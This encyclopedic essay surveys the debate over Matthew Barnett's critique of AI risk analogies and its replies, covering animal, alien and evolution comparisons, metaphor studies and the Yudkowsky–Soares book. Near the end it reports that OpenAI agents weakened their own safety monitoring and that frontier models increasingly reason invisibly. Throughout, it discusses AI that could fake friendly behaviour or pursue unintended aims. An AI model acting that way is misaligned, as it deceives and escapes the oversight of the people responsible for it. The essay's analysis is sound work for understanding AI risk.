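# Matthew Barnett's "Against most AI risk analogies" and the replies to it

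## What Barnett argued

Matthew Barnett's short essay *Against most AI risk analogies* (2024) objects to most of the analogies people use to argue that artificial intelligence could be dangerous. Writers often liken future AI to something more familiar, such as an alien species, a baby chimpanzee or an engineered virus. Barnett thinks audiences take these comparisons as evidence about AI, when most show only that a bad outcome could happen. He wants people to argue instead from what they know about how engineers build and train AI systems.

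Much of the worry about AI concerns misalignment, which means an AI system pursuing aims that its makers did not intend. The systems that people worry about most did not exist when Barnett wrote, so nobody could examine one directly, which is one reason analogies are so common in this debate. Defenders of such analogies replied to the essay. The dispute resumed in 2025 and 2026 over the parables in a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of whom Barnett's essay quotes.

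### History of the post

Barnett is an AI researcher who used to work at Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies what drives progress in AI and forecasts its effects. Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025) that he went on to the startup Mechanize with two other Epoch researchers, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil. In *Mechanize, Inc* (2025), the three announced that they would build simulated workplaces and training data to enable "the full automation of the economy". Barnett now has a commercial stake in AI progress, but the essay came out fifteen months before the company did, and its reasoning doesn't depend on who wrote it.

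Barnett posted the essay on LessWrong, the main discussion forum of the rationalist community, and on the Effective Altruism Forum (EA Forum), which serves a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. Rationalists are interested in reasoning well and have argued about AI risk for many years. Readers of both forums were familiar with AI risk analogies, and many had used them.

Barnett first made the argument in a comment on the EA Forum, where he criticized only two comparisons, that AIs could be like aliens and that AIs could treat humans the way humans treat animals. He called both almost completely wrong. In his post of 14 January 2024, he extended the criticism to most AI risk analogies and quoted ten of them.

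Barnett then softened his wording in a revised version titled *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (2024). He had originally written that analogies used as arguments are misleading "the majority of the time", and he changed this to "a large fraction of the time". He had called the analogies he quoted "generally shallow and misleading", but now wrote only that they "can be" shallow. He had told readers to stop relying on analogies, and now told them to "largely" stop. He also added that he was not calling the ten examples bad in every context, and clarified that he was mostly wary of letting arguments depend on analogies.

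The edits matter for judging the replies because they narrow Barnett's thesis. In the revised version, an analogy may help to explain a conclusion but should not be the basis for it. A general ban on analogies would be easy to refute, since everyone uses them, and Barnett admits that he does too.

### The ten examples

Four of the ten comparisons are about how foreign an AI's mind might be. The computer scientist Stuart Russell says building AI is "sort of like" inviting a superior alien species to be our slaves forever. Rob Wiblin, a podcast host, imagines trying to predict how octopuses will think before any octopus exists, with only their sea-snail ancestors to study. The journalist Ezra Klein describes programmers as casting spells without knowing what will come through the portal. Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI risk, compares the AI to an unseen actress. Users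 meet the character she plays, which for now tells them little about her.

Soares and Ajeya Cotra are concerned with an AI's aims. Soares, who works with Yudkowsky, expects that at some point an AI's abilities will leap ahead and its good behaviour will fail to carry over. He compares this to human evolution, which selected apes for inclusive genetic fitness (success in passing on genes, through one's own offspring and through relatives) but produced humans who do not have that fitness as their goal. Cotra, who researches AI risk, points to corporations such as Coca-Cola, which consists entirely of people but does not pursue a simple average of what they want.

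Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith offer analogies for losing control of AI. Wiener recalls the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, because people may not know until too late when to turn off a machine that works faster than they can follow. Carlsmith suggests an engineered virus, which becomes harder to contain once it gets out. The remaining two quotations are about the stakes. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, compares an AI takeover to nuclear war, in which everybody loses. A writer who goes by SKLUUG says that AI risk is like *Terminator* because the AI might get smart and decide to kill us all.

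The ten analogies do not include the Spanish and Portuguese conquistadors, another comparison used in arguments about AI takeover. Barnett discussed them in a separate exchange in 2020.

Barnett objects to using analogies to argue for a conclusion, rather than only to explain one. He describes his list of quotations as random and gives most of them without the surrounding conversation or article, so a reader cannot tell from the list alone which speakers were arguing and which were only explaining.

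### How an argument by analogy works

An argument by analogy is an inference that what holds of some familiar thing (the comparison case) also holds of AI, because the two are alike in the ways that matter. With B for the comparison case, A for AI and C for the property in question, it runs:

1. B has C.
2. A is like B in the ways that matter for C.
3. So A has C.

Carlsmith's virus analogy easily fits this form, whatever he meant by it in conversation. The argument would be that an engineered virus gets harder to contain once it is out, that AI is like such a virus in the relevant ways, and that AI will therefore get harder to contain once it is out.

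An opponent can deny the claim about B, for instance by pointing to outbreaks that died down on their own. More often the dispute is over whether AI and viruses are similar in the ways that matter. Most of the many differences between them, such as software's lack of a protein shell, have no bearing on containment. But it may matter a great deal that a virus can copy itself in any susceptible host, while a large AI model needs powerful computers to run on. Anyone defending the analogy has to say which similarities count and why they would bring about C.

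That defence makes the virus analogy unnecessary. Suppose the defender says that AI will be hard to contain because it can copy itself, hide its copies and work around attempts to delete them. Those are claims about AI. If they are true, the conclusion follows without the analogy, and the analogy can't make up for them if they are false. This is what Barnett means by an object-level argument, one that starts from how people build, train and use AI systems and doesn't rely on a comparison.

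The argument can also mislead when both premises are true, because some other familiar thing may resemble AI just as closely and lack C. A speaker who mentions only the virus has not lied, but the listener has heard part of the evidence.

### The steps of the argument

Barnett starts by claiming that audiences consistently mistake analogies for arguments and that speakers often intend them as arguments.

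Barnett argues that most AI risk analogies, judged as arguments, show that an outcome is possible without showing that it is plausible. A single clear case is enough to show that something could happen, but it is nearly worthless for showing that it is likely enough to expect. His examples are the chimpanzee analogy, for which he thinks a golden retriever would have served equally well, and the analogy to human evolution, which he would replace with within-lifetime learning (what a brain learns from experience after birth).

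Barnett agrees that the chimpanzee example works well to refute the belief that a well-raised creature can never turn on the people who raised it. But the people he is arguing with mostly want to show more than that this can happen. He does not claim that AI systems will be aligned by default. He told one commenter that he thinks the question is uncertain, and that the chimpanzee example does nothing to settle it.

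Barnett also argues that an analogy can suggest more than the speaker intends. A speaker who compares AI development to summoning may mean only that developers cannot predict what their training methods will produce. A listener may also picture a creature that has its own purposes before anyone summons it, which is a large claim about AI that nobody has defended. Barnett thinks analogies usually leave the audience with "a detailed-yet-false picture", even when the speaker is not offering them as models of AI.

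He also thinks that speakers choose analogies for the image they evoke, when they should look for the most natural comparison. Part of his evidence is that people who worry about AI risk apply a double standard. They are quick to criticize comparisons of AI to a toaster or Google Maps. Cotra, for example, objects that programmers decided what Google Maps should look like and wrote code accordingly, while nobody builds modern AI systems that way. Barnett accepts this objection but asks why the same people do not examine the chimpanzee analogy as strictly.

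Barnett concludes that people should rest their case on detailed object-level arguments, but he does not supply one. The essay sketches the future he expects, in which AI systems grow up inside human society, though he labels the sketch a picture and not an argument. When a critic asked for a worked alternative, he replied that he hoped to write one and that his point about analogies could stand without it. That seems logically right, since a person can show that an argument is weak without having a better one. But the reply leaves open whether better arguments are available for systems that do not exist yet.

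### Three uses of an analogy

In a footnote to the revised text, Barnett separates three things that people do with analogies and gives a verdict on each:

- **Explaining a new concept to someone.** An analogy may be good for this. It is generally bad as an argument.
- **Evoking a picture.** There is nothing wrong with this if the speaker is telling a story or conveying how they personally see the matter. Again, it is generally bad as an argument.
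- **Serving as a case in a reference class.** A reference class is the set of past cases that a new case belongs with when someone estimates how likely an outcome is, and the base rate is how often the outcome occurred across that set. Barnett considers analogies of this sort weak until someone makes them rigorous, by looking for all the relevant cases and not just the ones that suit the conclusion.

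The same sentence can serve any of these purposes. Hinton's remark about nuclear weapons explains what it means for a loss to fall on everyone. If he meant that dangerous technologies tend to end in disaster, that would be a different sort of claim and would need a good deal of historical evidence. The footnote is useful mainly because it requires speakers to state which claim they are making.

### Evidence on what analogies do to audiences

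Readers can check Barnett's points about possibility and selective choice by reasoning alone. His claim that analogies give people false mental pictures is about psychology, and he cites no experiments to support it. The closest evidence comes from a series of studies on metaphors for crime.

In *Metaphors We Think With* (2011), Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave 485 students a paragraph about rising crime in a fictional city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions had the same crime statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74% of the students who read about a beast proposed enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read about a virus. The rest favoured social reform. Only 15 students, or 3%, identified the metaphor as the most influential part of the text. Nearly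 all the others pointed to the statistics.

The gap was about as large (71% against 54%) in a second experiment, in which the two versions differed by a single word. It vanished when participants supplied a synonym for "beast" or "virus" before reading a version without the metaphor. In two further experiments, participants chose which issue to investigate, and the metaphor affected their choice when it came at the start of the report but not at the end. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor shapes how people take in what they read next. In *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), the two psychologists found that the effect persisted when people chose from a list of solutions.

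Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) tried to reproduce this in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*. They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a neutral version that called crime a "problem". They found no effect of the metaphor in any of them. The first three were too small to detect a weak effect reliably, but the fourth had 1,026 participants. Its average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the neutral text, on a scale from 0 to 2 where 2 means that both of a person's top choices were enforcement measures. In the two experiments that also measured opinions beforehand, reading any of the versions moved people towards enforcement.

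Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015). One of the listed measures was a neighbourhood watch programme, which both teams had counted as enforcement. By 2014 people saw it as closer to reform, rating it 37 on a scale from 0 (reform) to 100 (enforcement), whereas an earlier and much smaller sample had rated it 59. With that answer recoded, the data from the largest of the four failed replications showed an effect. Recoding someone else's data after a null result is not very persuasive by itself. Two new experiments, with 526 and 521 participants, showed the effect again. They are better evidence because the second dropped the disputed option and offered only street patrols or school reform.

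Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, tested 115 people and reported a successful replication, but the evidence was too weak to settle the matter. The result was significant (p = 0.034) only on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference in the predicted direction alone, and only after they excluded the quarter of answers that mixed both kinds of measure equally.

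The studies suggest that a metaphor can shift what people recommend, probably by a small amount that depends on the wording and the answer options. That gives Barnett some support, particularly since so few participants thought the metaphor had affected them. But Barnett is worried about false beliefs, and the experimenters asked what a city should do about crime, not what participants believed about it or how likely they thought any outcome was. Most people also already have opinions about crime. An AI analogy might have a larger effect on someone who knows little about AI, and a smaller one on a regular reader of LessWrong.

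None of these experiments dealt with AI. A direct test would give some readers the chimpanzee analogy, some the golden retriever analogy and some no analogy, then ask each group how likely they think misalignment is. Barnett did not claim to have such evidence. When a commenter on LessWrong disputed what the word "alien" suggests to people, he conceded that it was "obviously hard for me to prove what's going on in people's minds", and described what the word brought to mind for him.

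## Comparing AI to aliens and animals

### The chimpanzee and the golden retriever

Cotra compared AI to a baby chimpanzee in an interview that Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris published as *Ajeya Cotra on accidentally teaching AI models to deceive us* (2023). When Wiblin asked which mental pictures of AI she found useful, she described people who raise lion cubs or baby chimpanzees, an image she took from a podcast about art. The animal may be charming, but it is fundamentally alien to its keepers and could tear off their faces as an adult, however well they raise it. Wiblin added that the chimpanzee may seem to be learning that people are trustworthy but draw different conclusions because it has a different kind of mind.

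Barnett suspected that Cotra did not choose his alternative, the golden retriever, because it would have undermined her thesis.

People have bred dogs, but not chimpanzees, for thousands of years to live with humans, so a careful upbringing starts from a very different temperament in each case. The chimpanzee is the better comparison if AI training is like an upbringing, which works on a nature that the trainer did not choose, while the retriever is better if training is like breeding, because developers shape the temperament itself and discard the versions they dislike. Studying either animal won't settle which of these training resembles, but comparing them shows where people disagree. RobertM, a commenter on the EA Forum, defended analogies as a quick way for people to find out where their views differ.

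Another commenter there, Chris Leong, thought the chimpanzee analogy was useful because many people picture AI as a child and assume that treating it kindly and raising it well will make it moral. He thought the analogy reminds them that nature matters as well as nurture, and that appearances can deceive. Barnett agreed that appearances can deceive but saw no strong reason to think they do with AI. He asked what evidence there was that a reasonably good training regime would fail.

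Three months later, he offered some evidence in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes*, a thread of short posts. After dozens of hours of testing GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, he judged it more law-abiding, thoughtful and ethical than a large fraction of humans, even in strange thought experiments that were almost certainly not in its training data. He admitted that GPT-4 might be faking, but found it more plausible that its good behaviour was real and carried over to new situations. He had asked other people for this kind of object-level argument. It does not fully answer Leong, because puppies and baby chimpanzees both behave well, and the disagreement is about how the adult will behave.

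Barnett and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, did not use animal analogies when they debated whether people could train AI systems smarter than themselves. Barnett argued that judging an action is usually easier than producing it, so people should be able to train a system slightly smarter than themselves, use it to help train a smarter one, and so on. Greenblatt replied that by this reasoning GPT-2, a far weaker model, could oversee GPT-4 through a chain of models in between. He cited experiments in which such a chain helped with chess puzzles but not with judging a chatbot's answers. He allowed that the chain might work if every model in it reasoned carefully about what people would want, but he thought this unlikely.

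### Google Maps

Leong also thought Barnett was being unfair to the interview. Just after the chimpanzee came up, Wiblin said he assumed that people who aren't worried about AI picture something like a can opener or a toaster. To be more sympathetic, he then suggested a tool designed for a purpose, and Cotra gave Google Maps as an example. Leong thought comparing different mental pictures was a good guard against bias, though he would have liked the speakers to discuss a golden retriever or a child as well.

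Barnett replied that most intelligent optimists do not reason about AI as if it were Google Maps. When Leong answered that lots of people do think of AI as a tool, Barnett called the Google Maps view a "weakman", meaning a real but weak version of the other side's view. He named Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson as optimists who see AI differently.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early version of the comparison in 2012, so pessimists did not invent it. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a LessWrong post, quotes it. Karnofsky was criticizing the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, for neglecting the difference between AI tools and AI agents. He observed that Google Maps is far better than he is at planning routes but has no "utility" that it tries to maximize. Barnett knew about this precedent and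 answered that it came before the deep learning revolution.

Leong was talking about how many people hold the view, and Barnett about whether its best defenders do, so both could be right. Neither gave figures. Barnett has the better case on the fairness of the interview. Cotra needed only one sentence to explain why AI is unlike Google Maps. Beating such a weak alternative does little to show that the chimpanzee is a good comparison, and the retriever would have been a harder test.

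### Aliens

Cotra described the chimpanzee as alien to its keepers, and Russell compared AI to aliens directly. Barnett thinks the word "alien" suggests three things about AI. Aliens share no history with humans, because they evolved separately. In Hollywood films, they relentlessly pursue a single goal, such as extermination. They also lack human social and cultural concepts. Barnett thinks it is an open question how far future AIs will have these features, and he does not want people to assume the answer.

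He was replying to a commenter on LessWrong who thought that comparing AI to aliens suggests only that we are ignorant about AI. People can easily imagine aliens that are friendly, hostile or uninterested in humans, so the commenter did not expect the comparison to give anyone a detailed but wrong model of AI. The commenter thought today's language models were a more dangerous comparison because the likeness is so natural. It may make people overconfident that familiar patterns will continue, for instance that developers can keep training systems safely with their current understanding.

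However, if comparing AI to aliens only conveys that we don't know what AI will be like, it gives no reason to expect a bad outcome. If listeners become more worried, the worry must come from something else, possibly from films about aliens. A speaker could argue that most of the aims an AI might end up with would be bad for people, but that is a claim about AI and needs its own argument.

Of Barnett's three associations, the lack of shared concepts fits language models worst, since they learn from human writing. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because an AI could understand human morality without caring about it, as a swindler does.

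Some of Barnett's critics were willing to give up the analogies to aliens and animals. Rafael Harth, replying to the original EA Forum comment, called them stupid but defended the analogy to the sorcerer's apprentice, which he thought shares important features with the classic account of AI risk.

### Whether a comparison can be bad in itself

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected to ranking comparison cases at all. He argued that future AI is like aliens, domesticated animals and today's language models in some ways and very unlike them in others, so whether a comparison is useful depends on the point the speaker is making. As an example, he opened a physics textbook at random and found a comparison between electromagnetic fields and shaking strings, which is useful even though the two are very different.

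Barnett broadly agreed but complained that people object to some analogies more than others. When he compared AIs to domesticated animals, he got much more pushback, at least on LessWrong, than he thought he would have got for comparing them to aliens. This seemed irrational to him because nobody has ever met an alien, whereas domestic animals and language models are real, and most people already call language models AI. He admitted that his memory of the pushback was unreliable, and he had no count of the objections.

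Byrnes conceded that some LessWrong readers downvote anything that sounds insufficiently gloomy without thinking much about it, but he suggested that others may have disagreed with Barnett's point. He argued that if people are wrongly policing comparisons with domestic animals, they should stop, and Barnett should not ask them to police comparisons with aliens too. He also thought the shared label "AI" doesn't prove much, since it covers very different kinds of program. He doubted the hypothesis that dangerous future systems will closely resemble language models. Another reply to Barnett was that being real or familiar does not make something similar to AI.

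The commenter who had defended the comparison to aliens said the pushback was uneven because people have limited time, so they challenge bad arguments for conclusions they reject and let bad arguments for their own conclusions pass. The commenter added that worrying too much about AI would delay its benefits and somewhat increase other risks, but worrying too little could kill everyone. This may well explain the pattern, but it is a poor excuse for it, because a community that checks only the arguments it dislikes will become overconfident, whatever the stakes.

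Byrnes later applied his principle to David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, which argued that AI and dangerous pathogens differ too much for the comparison to help, partly because AI could attack many more kinds of target and had far weaker safety standards. Byrnes replied that nobody can weigh similarities against differences in general, and that readers would cite the post to dismiss sound comparisons. His example was a warning that governments may neglect AI risk even after a serious accident, as they neglected pandemics after COVID-19. Manheim answered that ideal reasoners could make such distinctions, but that people were not making them.

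Manheim's answer is close to Barnett's worry about audiences, which Byrnes had already partly granted. Byrnes told Barnett that people who use an analogy to make a valid point usually also choose words whose emotional tone supports it. Byrnes's test can therefore expose an argument that fails on its own terms, but it does little to stop listeners from picking up extra beliefs from a sound one.

### Barnett's picture of the future

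Barnett contrasted the alien and chimpanzee analogies with the future he expected, in which AIs would be "born directly into our society" and developers would shape them to fill largely human roles. They would learn from human data, share many human concepts and provide friendship to hundreds of millions of people. Developers would inspect and select them, and directly engineer their behavior. Progress would probably be gradual, with no sudden arrival of a super-powerful agent, and regulation would increase dramatically as AI began to have large effects. He added that plenty could still go wrong.

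On LessWrong, Thane Ruthenis objected that Barnett's description of AIs was also an analogy. Describing them as born into society and befriending the people around them makes them sound like human children, and so unlikely to kill everyone. Ruthenis argued that if the passage had first described AIs as incomprehensible alien minds with goals loosely derived from a snapshot of the internet, it would be alarming to read that they would be everywhere, constantly interacting with people. Ruthenis considered a hidden analogy worse than an open one because readers may mistake it for a technical argument and cannot easily see which assumptions to challenge.

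Barnett replied that he had put the passage in a separate section and was being deliberately evocative. The original text did introduce it as a picture for comparison, but he added the statement that it "is not an argument" only after Ruthenis complained. His defence is still fair, since his case against analogies does not depend on the picture. But Ruthenis was right to detect a comparison to children. In April 2024, while discussing what AIs deserve rather than whether they are safe, Barnett wrote that he would be happy to grant unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would grant it to human children who did not share his exact values.

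Manheim objected to a different phrase, Barnett's description of his picture as a "straightforward extrapolation" of trends in 2024. He called this reasoning by analogy with extra steps, and pointed out that the word "straightforward" draws on the idea that moving in a straight line is simpler or better. He also argued that Barnett had given neither a detailed mechanism nor concrete predictions, whereas an explicit analogy at least lets everyone see what the argument is. Barnett did not reply to him on the EA Forum. Byrnes had similarly objected that Barnett's earlier comment likened future AI to a better version of today's language models, when developers might train future systems in an entirely different way.

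A word's origin proves little, so Byrnes's version is stronger. Extrapolation assumes that later systems will resemble earlier ones, but it has a causal basis that the alien comparison lacks, because companies often build new systems with methods and data they used for old ones. It also produces predictions that people can check.

Barnett later supported one of those expectations by arguing, in April 2024, that societies tend to regulate technologies too heavily. He found it difficult to name even one that was underregulated. Greenblatt suggested synthetic biology and gain-of-function research, which includes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, as examples. Barnett's argument relies on a reference class, so by his own standard it is weak until someone searches for all the relevant cases.

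By December 2026, part of the picture has come true. More than a billion people use AI. Progress has been very fast, but it has come through a succession of models from competing companies. Regulation has also grown. The Next Web (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* that the European Commission had gained these powers over general-purpose AI. The expectation that engineering would determine behaviour has held up worst. ABC News (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. AI is also becoming harder to inspect. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. These findings do not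 make the chimpanzee a good analogy for AI, since OpenAI thought its agents might merely have been too persistent, though it had no satisfying explanation.

### Public messages without analogies

Leong thought giving up analogies would be a mistake, even if they are risky, because few people are strong abstract thinkers and most need something concrete. SKLUUG agreed that analogies are good for public communication, though not for deep understanding. He also said his *Terminator* line was not an analogy in the same sense as the others on Barnett's list, because the film is about an AI that goes rogue and so portrays the concern literally. That seems right, although viewers may still pick up false details from the film.

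Ruthenis asked Barnett for an example of what he wanted, an object-level argument without analogies that was also short, evocative and clear to the general public. Barnett did not supply one. Ruthenis said that detailed arguments already existed, and that for every snappy post by Yudkowsky about an unseen actress there was a very long one setting out his model, but suspected that no public message met all the conditions.

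Byrnes took a more extreme position in his exchange with Manheim, arguing that people cannot communicate, or even think, without analogies, because they understand every new phrase through earlier experience. Even "AI runs on computer chips" makes a listener think of other things that run on chips. Barnett, however, was objecting to arguments that depend on a comparison case, which a plain statement about computer chips does not. If such statements counted as analogies, nobody could follow his advice. Manheim's distinction was more useful. He accepted comparisons that specify what is similar, such as saying that AI can proliferate as nuclear weapons can, but opposed sweeping ones, such as saying that governments should regulate AI the way they regulate pathogens.

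Cotra may have come closest to meeting Ruthenis's request when she objected to the Google Maps comparison by saying that nobody designs a modern AI system and then codes it to match. Her point is short, a newcomer can follow it, and it holds without any mention of Google Maps. It helps explain why an AI might surprise its makers, but not why the surprise would be dangerous. A message that explained the danger would also have to cover what aims AI systems are likely to acquire and how much harm they could do in pursuing them.

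## Comparing AI training to human evolution

The best-known argument about which aims AI systems will acquire compares their training to human evolution. Barnett's list of analogies includes Soares's version. Natural selection favoured inclusive genetic fitness, but humans pursue food, sex and friendship, and they invented contraception. Similarly, an AI system trained on one objective may pursue a different one, which researchers call inner misalignment.

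The comparison matches up the parts like this:

| Human evolution | AI training |
|---|---|
| Natural selection | Gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting their parameters to reduce error |
| Inclusive genetic fitness | The training objective |
| The genome | The network's parameters |
| The ancestral environment | Training |
| The modern environment | Deployment, when people use the finished system |

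In *Why would an AI steer toward anything other than what it was...* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares explain why good performance in training doesn't reveal an AI's aims. An AI that has learned to paint a barn red may care about red barns, or it may like bright colours, smooth arm movements or approving looks. Any of these aims would get the barn painted, but they would lead to very different behaviour if the AI became much smarter.

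As evidence about humans, Yudkowsky and Soares note that few people rushed to donate when sperm banks opened, although a donor could have hundreds of children. They also asked in an online poll whether people would pay a dollar so that a million children would each carry one of their chromosomes. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 51.1% said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares equate a million chromosomes with 21,739 children, dividing by the 46 chromosomes in a human cell. (A child gets only 23 from each parent, so the figure should be twice as high.) When the price was $10,000, the share who said yes fell to 30%. The two advise against taking the polls too seriously.

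*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), a LessWrong post, disputes the claim that humans are misaligned with evolution. It argues that selection favours traits rather than molecules of DNA, and that most people do want a future with many people like themselves in it. It adds that a stronger urge to reproduce might have left fewer humans alive today if it had kept them from building an industrial civilization. One commenter replied that humans produce babies at a rate far above chance but far below the maximum, so whether to call them aligned is a matter of interpretation. The commenter would still probably call an AI misaligned if it had the same relationship to its training signal.

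### Pope's objection

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher whom Barnett quotes in his 2024 post, objects to comparing the ancestral environment to training and the modern environment to deployment. People alive today have been learning since birth in a world with supermarkets and contraception, rather than growing up in the ancestral environment and then moving to the modern one. Pope therefore calls ancestral and modern humans different "training runs". Modern humans are like a fresh copy of the system that learned from different data, rather than a trained system given new inputs, so it is unsurprising that they behave differently from ancestral humans.

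Yudkowsky had cited ice cream, which has more sugar, salt and fat than anything our ancestors ate, as a case of evolved preferences going astray. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Pope replied that ancestors who ate sugary, salty and fatty foods had more children, so evolution produced brain circuits that reward eating them. When someone eats ice cream today, those circuits fire and make the person more inclined to eat it again. Pope advised developers not to reward AIs for bad actions, but admitted that this isn't easy, because they often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

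In the exchange over *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, he also argued that modern humans would behave differently from ancestral ones even if trained agents did exactly what their training rewarded, because each generation learns from different data. If so, the difference is poor evidence that training tends to produce strange aims.

This is a good objection to treating contraception as a failure in deployment, but it doesn't refute a more modest claim. Someone answering the question *Natural selection vs gradient descent* (2023) pointed out that a system trained on a reward need not have that reward as its goal, or even know what it is. Evolution is a fair example of this, but other examples would work equally well. Charlie Steiner added there that future systems may do a lot of meta-learning, or learning how to learn, which might make evolution the better comparison.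 An AI that kept learning after deployment, guided by reward signals it had acquired in training, would be in much the same position as a modern human with ancestral reward circuits.

### Within-lifetime learning and selective breeding

In 2024, Barnett asked why people trying to show that inner misalignment is plausible did not compare AI training to within-lifetime learning. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains that this learning and natural selection differ in scale. The animals in one generation perform many billions of learning steps, and everything they learned disappears when they die. Selection then slightly shifts the balance of traits. Gradient descent resembles within-lifetime learning more than selection because it directly changes the network that produces the behaviour.

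Jacob Buckman, a machine learning researcher, takes the opposite view in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. He argues that, under certain assumptions, the expected change in a trait follows the gradient of fitness, so gradient descent is a more efficient way to calculate the update that selection makes. He concedes that the comparison has weak points, since language models have more parameters than human DNA has bases, and a model at the start of a session can already do far more than a newborn.

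The learning comparison is also incomplete, according to *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* (2026), by another LessWrong writer. People cannot choose what their own brains reward, and brains often reward cruelty and lying, whereas AI developers choose what to reward, as dog breeders do. Dogs turned out fairly well, since many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The writer is less sure that superintelligent dogs would turn out well, because they might replace humanity with better owners.

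One of Yudkowsky and Soares's colleagues, speaking for himself, answered the breeding comparison with the example of tigers. Tigers are bright orange, but their prey can't easily tell orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for deer to see but left them conspicuous to humans. He argued that developers may likewise get good behaviour only in the respects they know how to check. Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer who also thinks AI may well kill everyone, objected that training favours simple networks among those that fit the data, rather than picking at random, so the colleague had to show that the simplest network is misaligned. The colleague agreed that training has this bias but doubted that it was strong enough to solve the problem.

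Davis had already set out both sides in *The Standard Analogy* (2024), a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir argues that evolution is our only example of an optimization process producing general intelligence, so its failure matters despite its differences from AI training. Doomimir adds that selective breeding also goes wrong. Selecting insects for small populations led them to eat larvae, and selecting the hens that laid the most eggs produced bullies that made their neighbours lay less. Simplicia replies that those breeders had not thought carefully about what they were selecting for, and that evolution's only feedback was which genes spread, while developers can give a network billions of examples of the output they want.

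Doomimir answers that chatbots seem good because developers optimized them to seem good, and that ancient humans would have looked devoted to genetic fitness. Simplicia thinks aliens watching those humans could have predicted that their descendants would care about sex, sugar and fun. The two characters eventually find that they disagree more deeply about how precisely an AI's aims must match ours. If survival requires getting 100 bits of information about those aims right, a random guess would succeed about once in 10^30 tries, and making models somewhat more humanlike barely helps. Simplicia suspects that a decent approximation would be enough. Comparing AI training to evolution can't settle this disagreement, because the disagreement is about what kind of future people could live with.

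### The book's parables

Yudkowsky and Soares made the evolution comparison central to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a mature AI's preferences will be practically impossible to predict and almost certainly incompatible with ours, and that a superintelligent AI with such preferences would kill everyone.

Barnett and his two co-founders at Mechanize criticized the book in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025). They complain that nearly every chapter opens with a parable or is itself a story, and that one of the three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. The chapter on why to expect misalignment includes about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens observing Earth and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary company, Galvanic, and its AI, Mink. Barnett and his co-founders say the chapter cites effectively no empirical research showing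 that current training methods produce alien motives.

Some readers who share the concerns about AI raised in the book have also been lukewarm about its parables. S.K., who annotated the Mechanize essay line by line on LessWrong, calls Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk that makes his arguments less well received but no less relevant, and then summarizes the book chapter by chapter using almost no parables. On the EA Forum, a commenter named Tristan found the general case for AI risk convincing but thought the book had not presented it well, and wanted critics to answer a stronger version. Yarrow Bouchard replied that critics may fairly treat a new and careful book as its authors' best statement of their case. Bouchard added that two reviewers, Will MacAskill and Clara Collier, had complained that the book took too little account of a decade of progress in deep learning.

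*The Evolution Argument Sucks* rejects even the defence that the comparison is only an illustration. It argues that if evolution is too unlike AI training to support the conclusion, a listener who feels enlightened by the comparison gains only a false sense of understanding. This argument is close to Barnett's 2024 complaint, but it is too strong as a general rule. The barn parable, for example, correctly illustrates that different motives can produce the same behaviour, even though it doesn't show which motives an AI will have.

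### Genomes and parameters

Barnett and colleagues argue that natural selection can adjust only the genome, while gradient descent adjusts every parameter in the network. The genome holds very little information compared with the brain, and none of what a person learns in life. Evolution is therefore like training an algorithm that then trains a network. The network's quirks will be hard to predict from the algorithm's objective, but this is weak evidence about a network that developers train directly on data they know.

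They give no figures, but Yudkowsky and Soares give one in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), another part of the book's supplement. The human genome has about 3 billion DNA bases. Each base is one of four letters and takes two bits to store, so the genome takes up about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive. For comparison, the language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, which take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, about a thousand times as much as the genome.

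Yudkowsky and Soares accept this difference but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends, but a small genome could not encode a complete guide to faking friendship, so the simplest solution was to build people who really were friendly. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of conversational patterns, so it needs that shortcut much less. An AI can learn to predict what friendly people say without becoming friendly, just as it can predict what drunk people say without getting drunk.

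This is the best reply to the Mechanize argument, because it explains why finer control over parameters might not give finer control over motives. But it also weakens the original comparison, because if the genome's small size helps explain why humans are sometimes honest, human evolution is a poor guide to what gradient descent will produce, good or bad. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves recommend using biological analogies with care.

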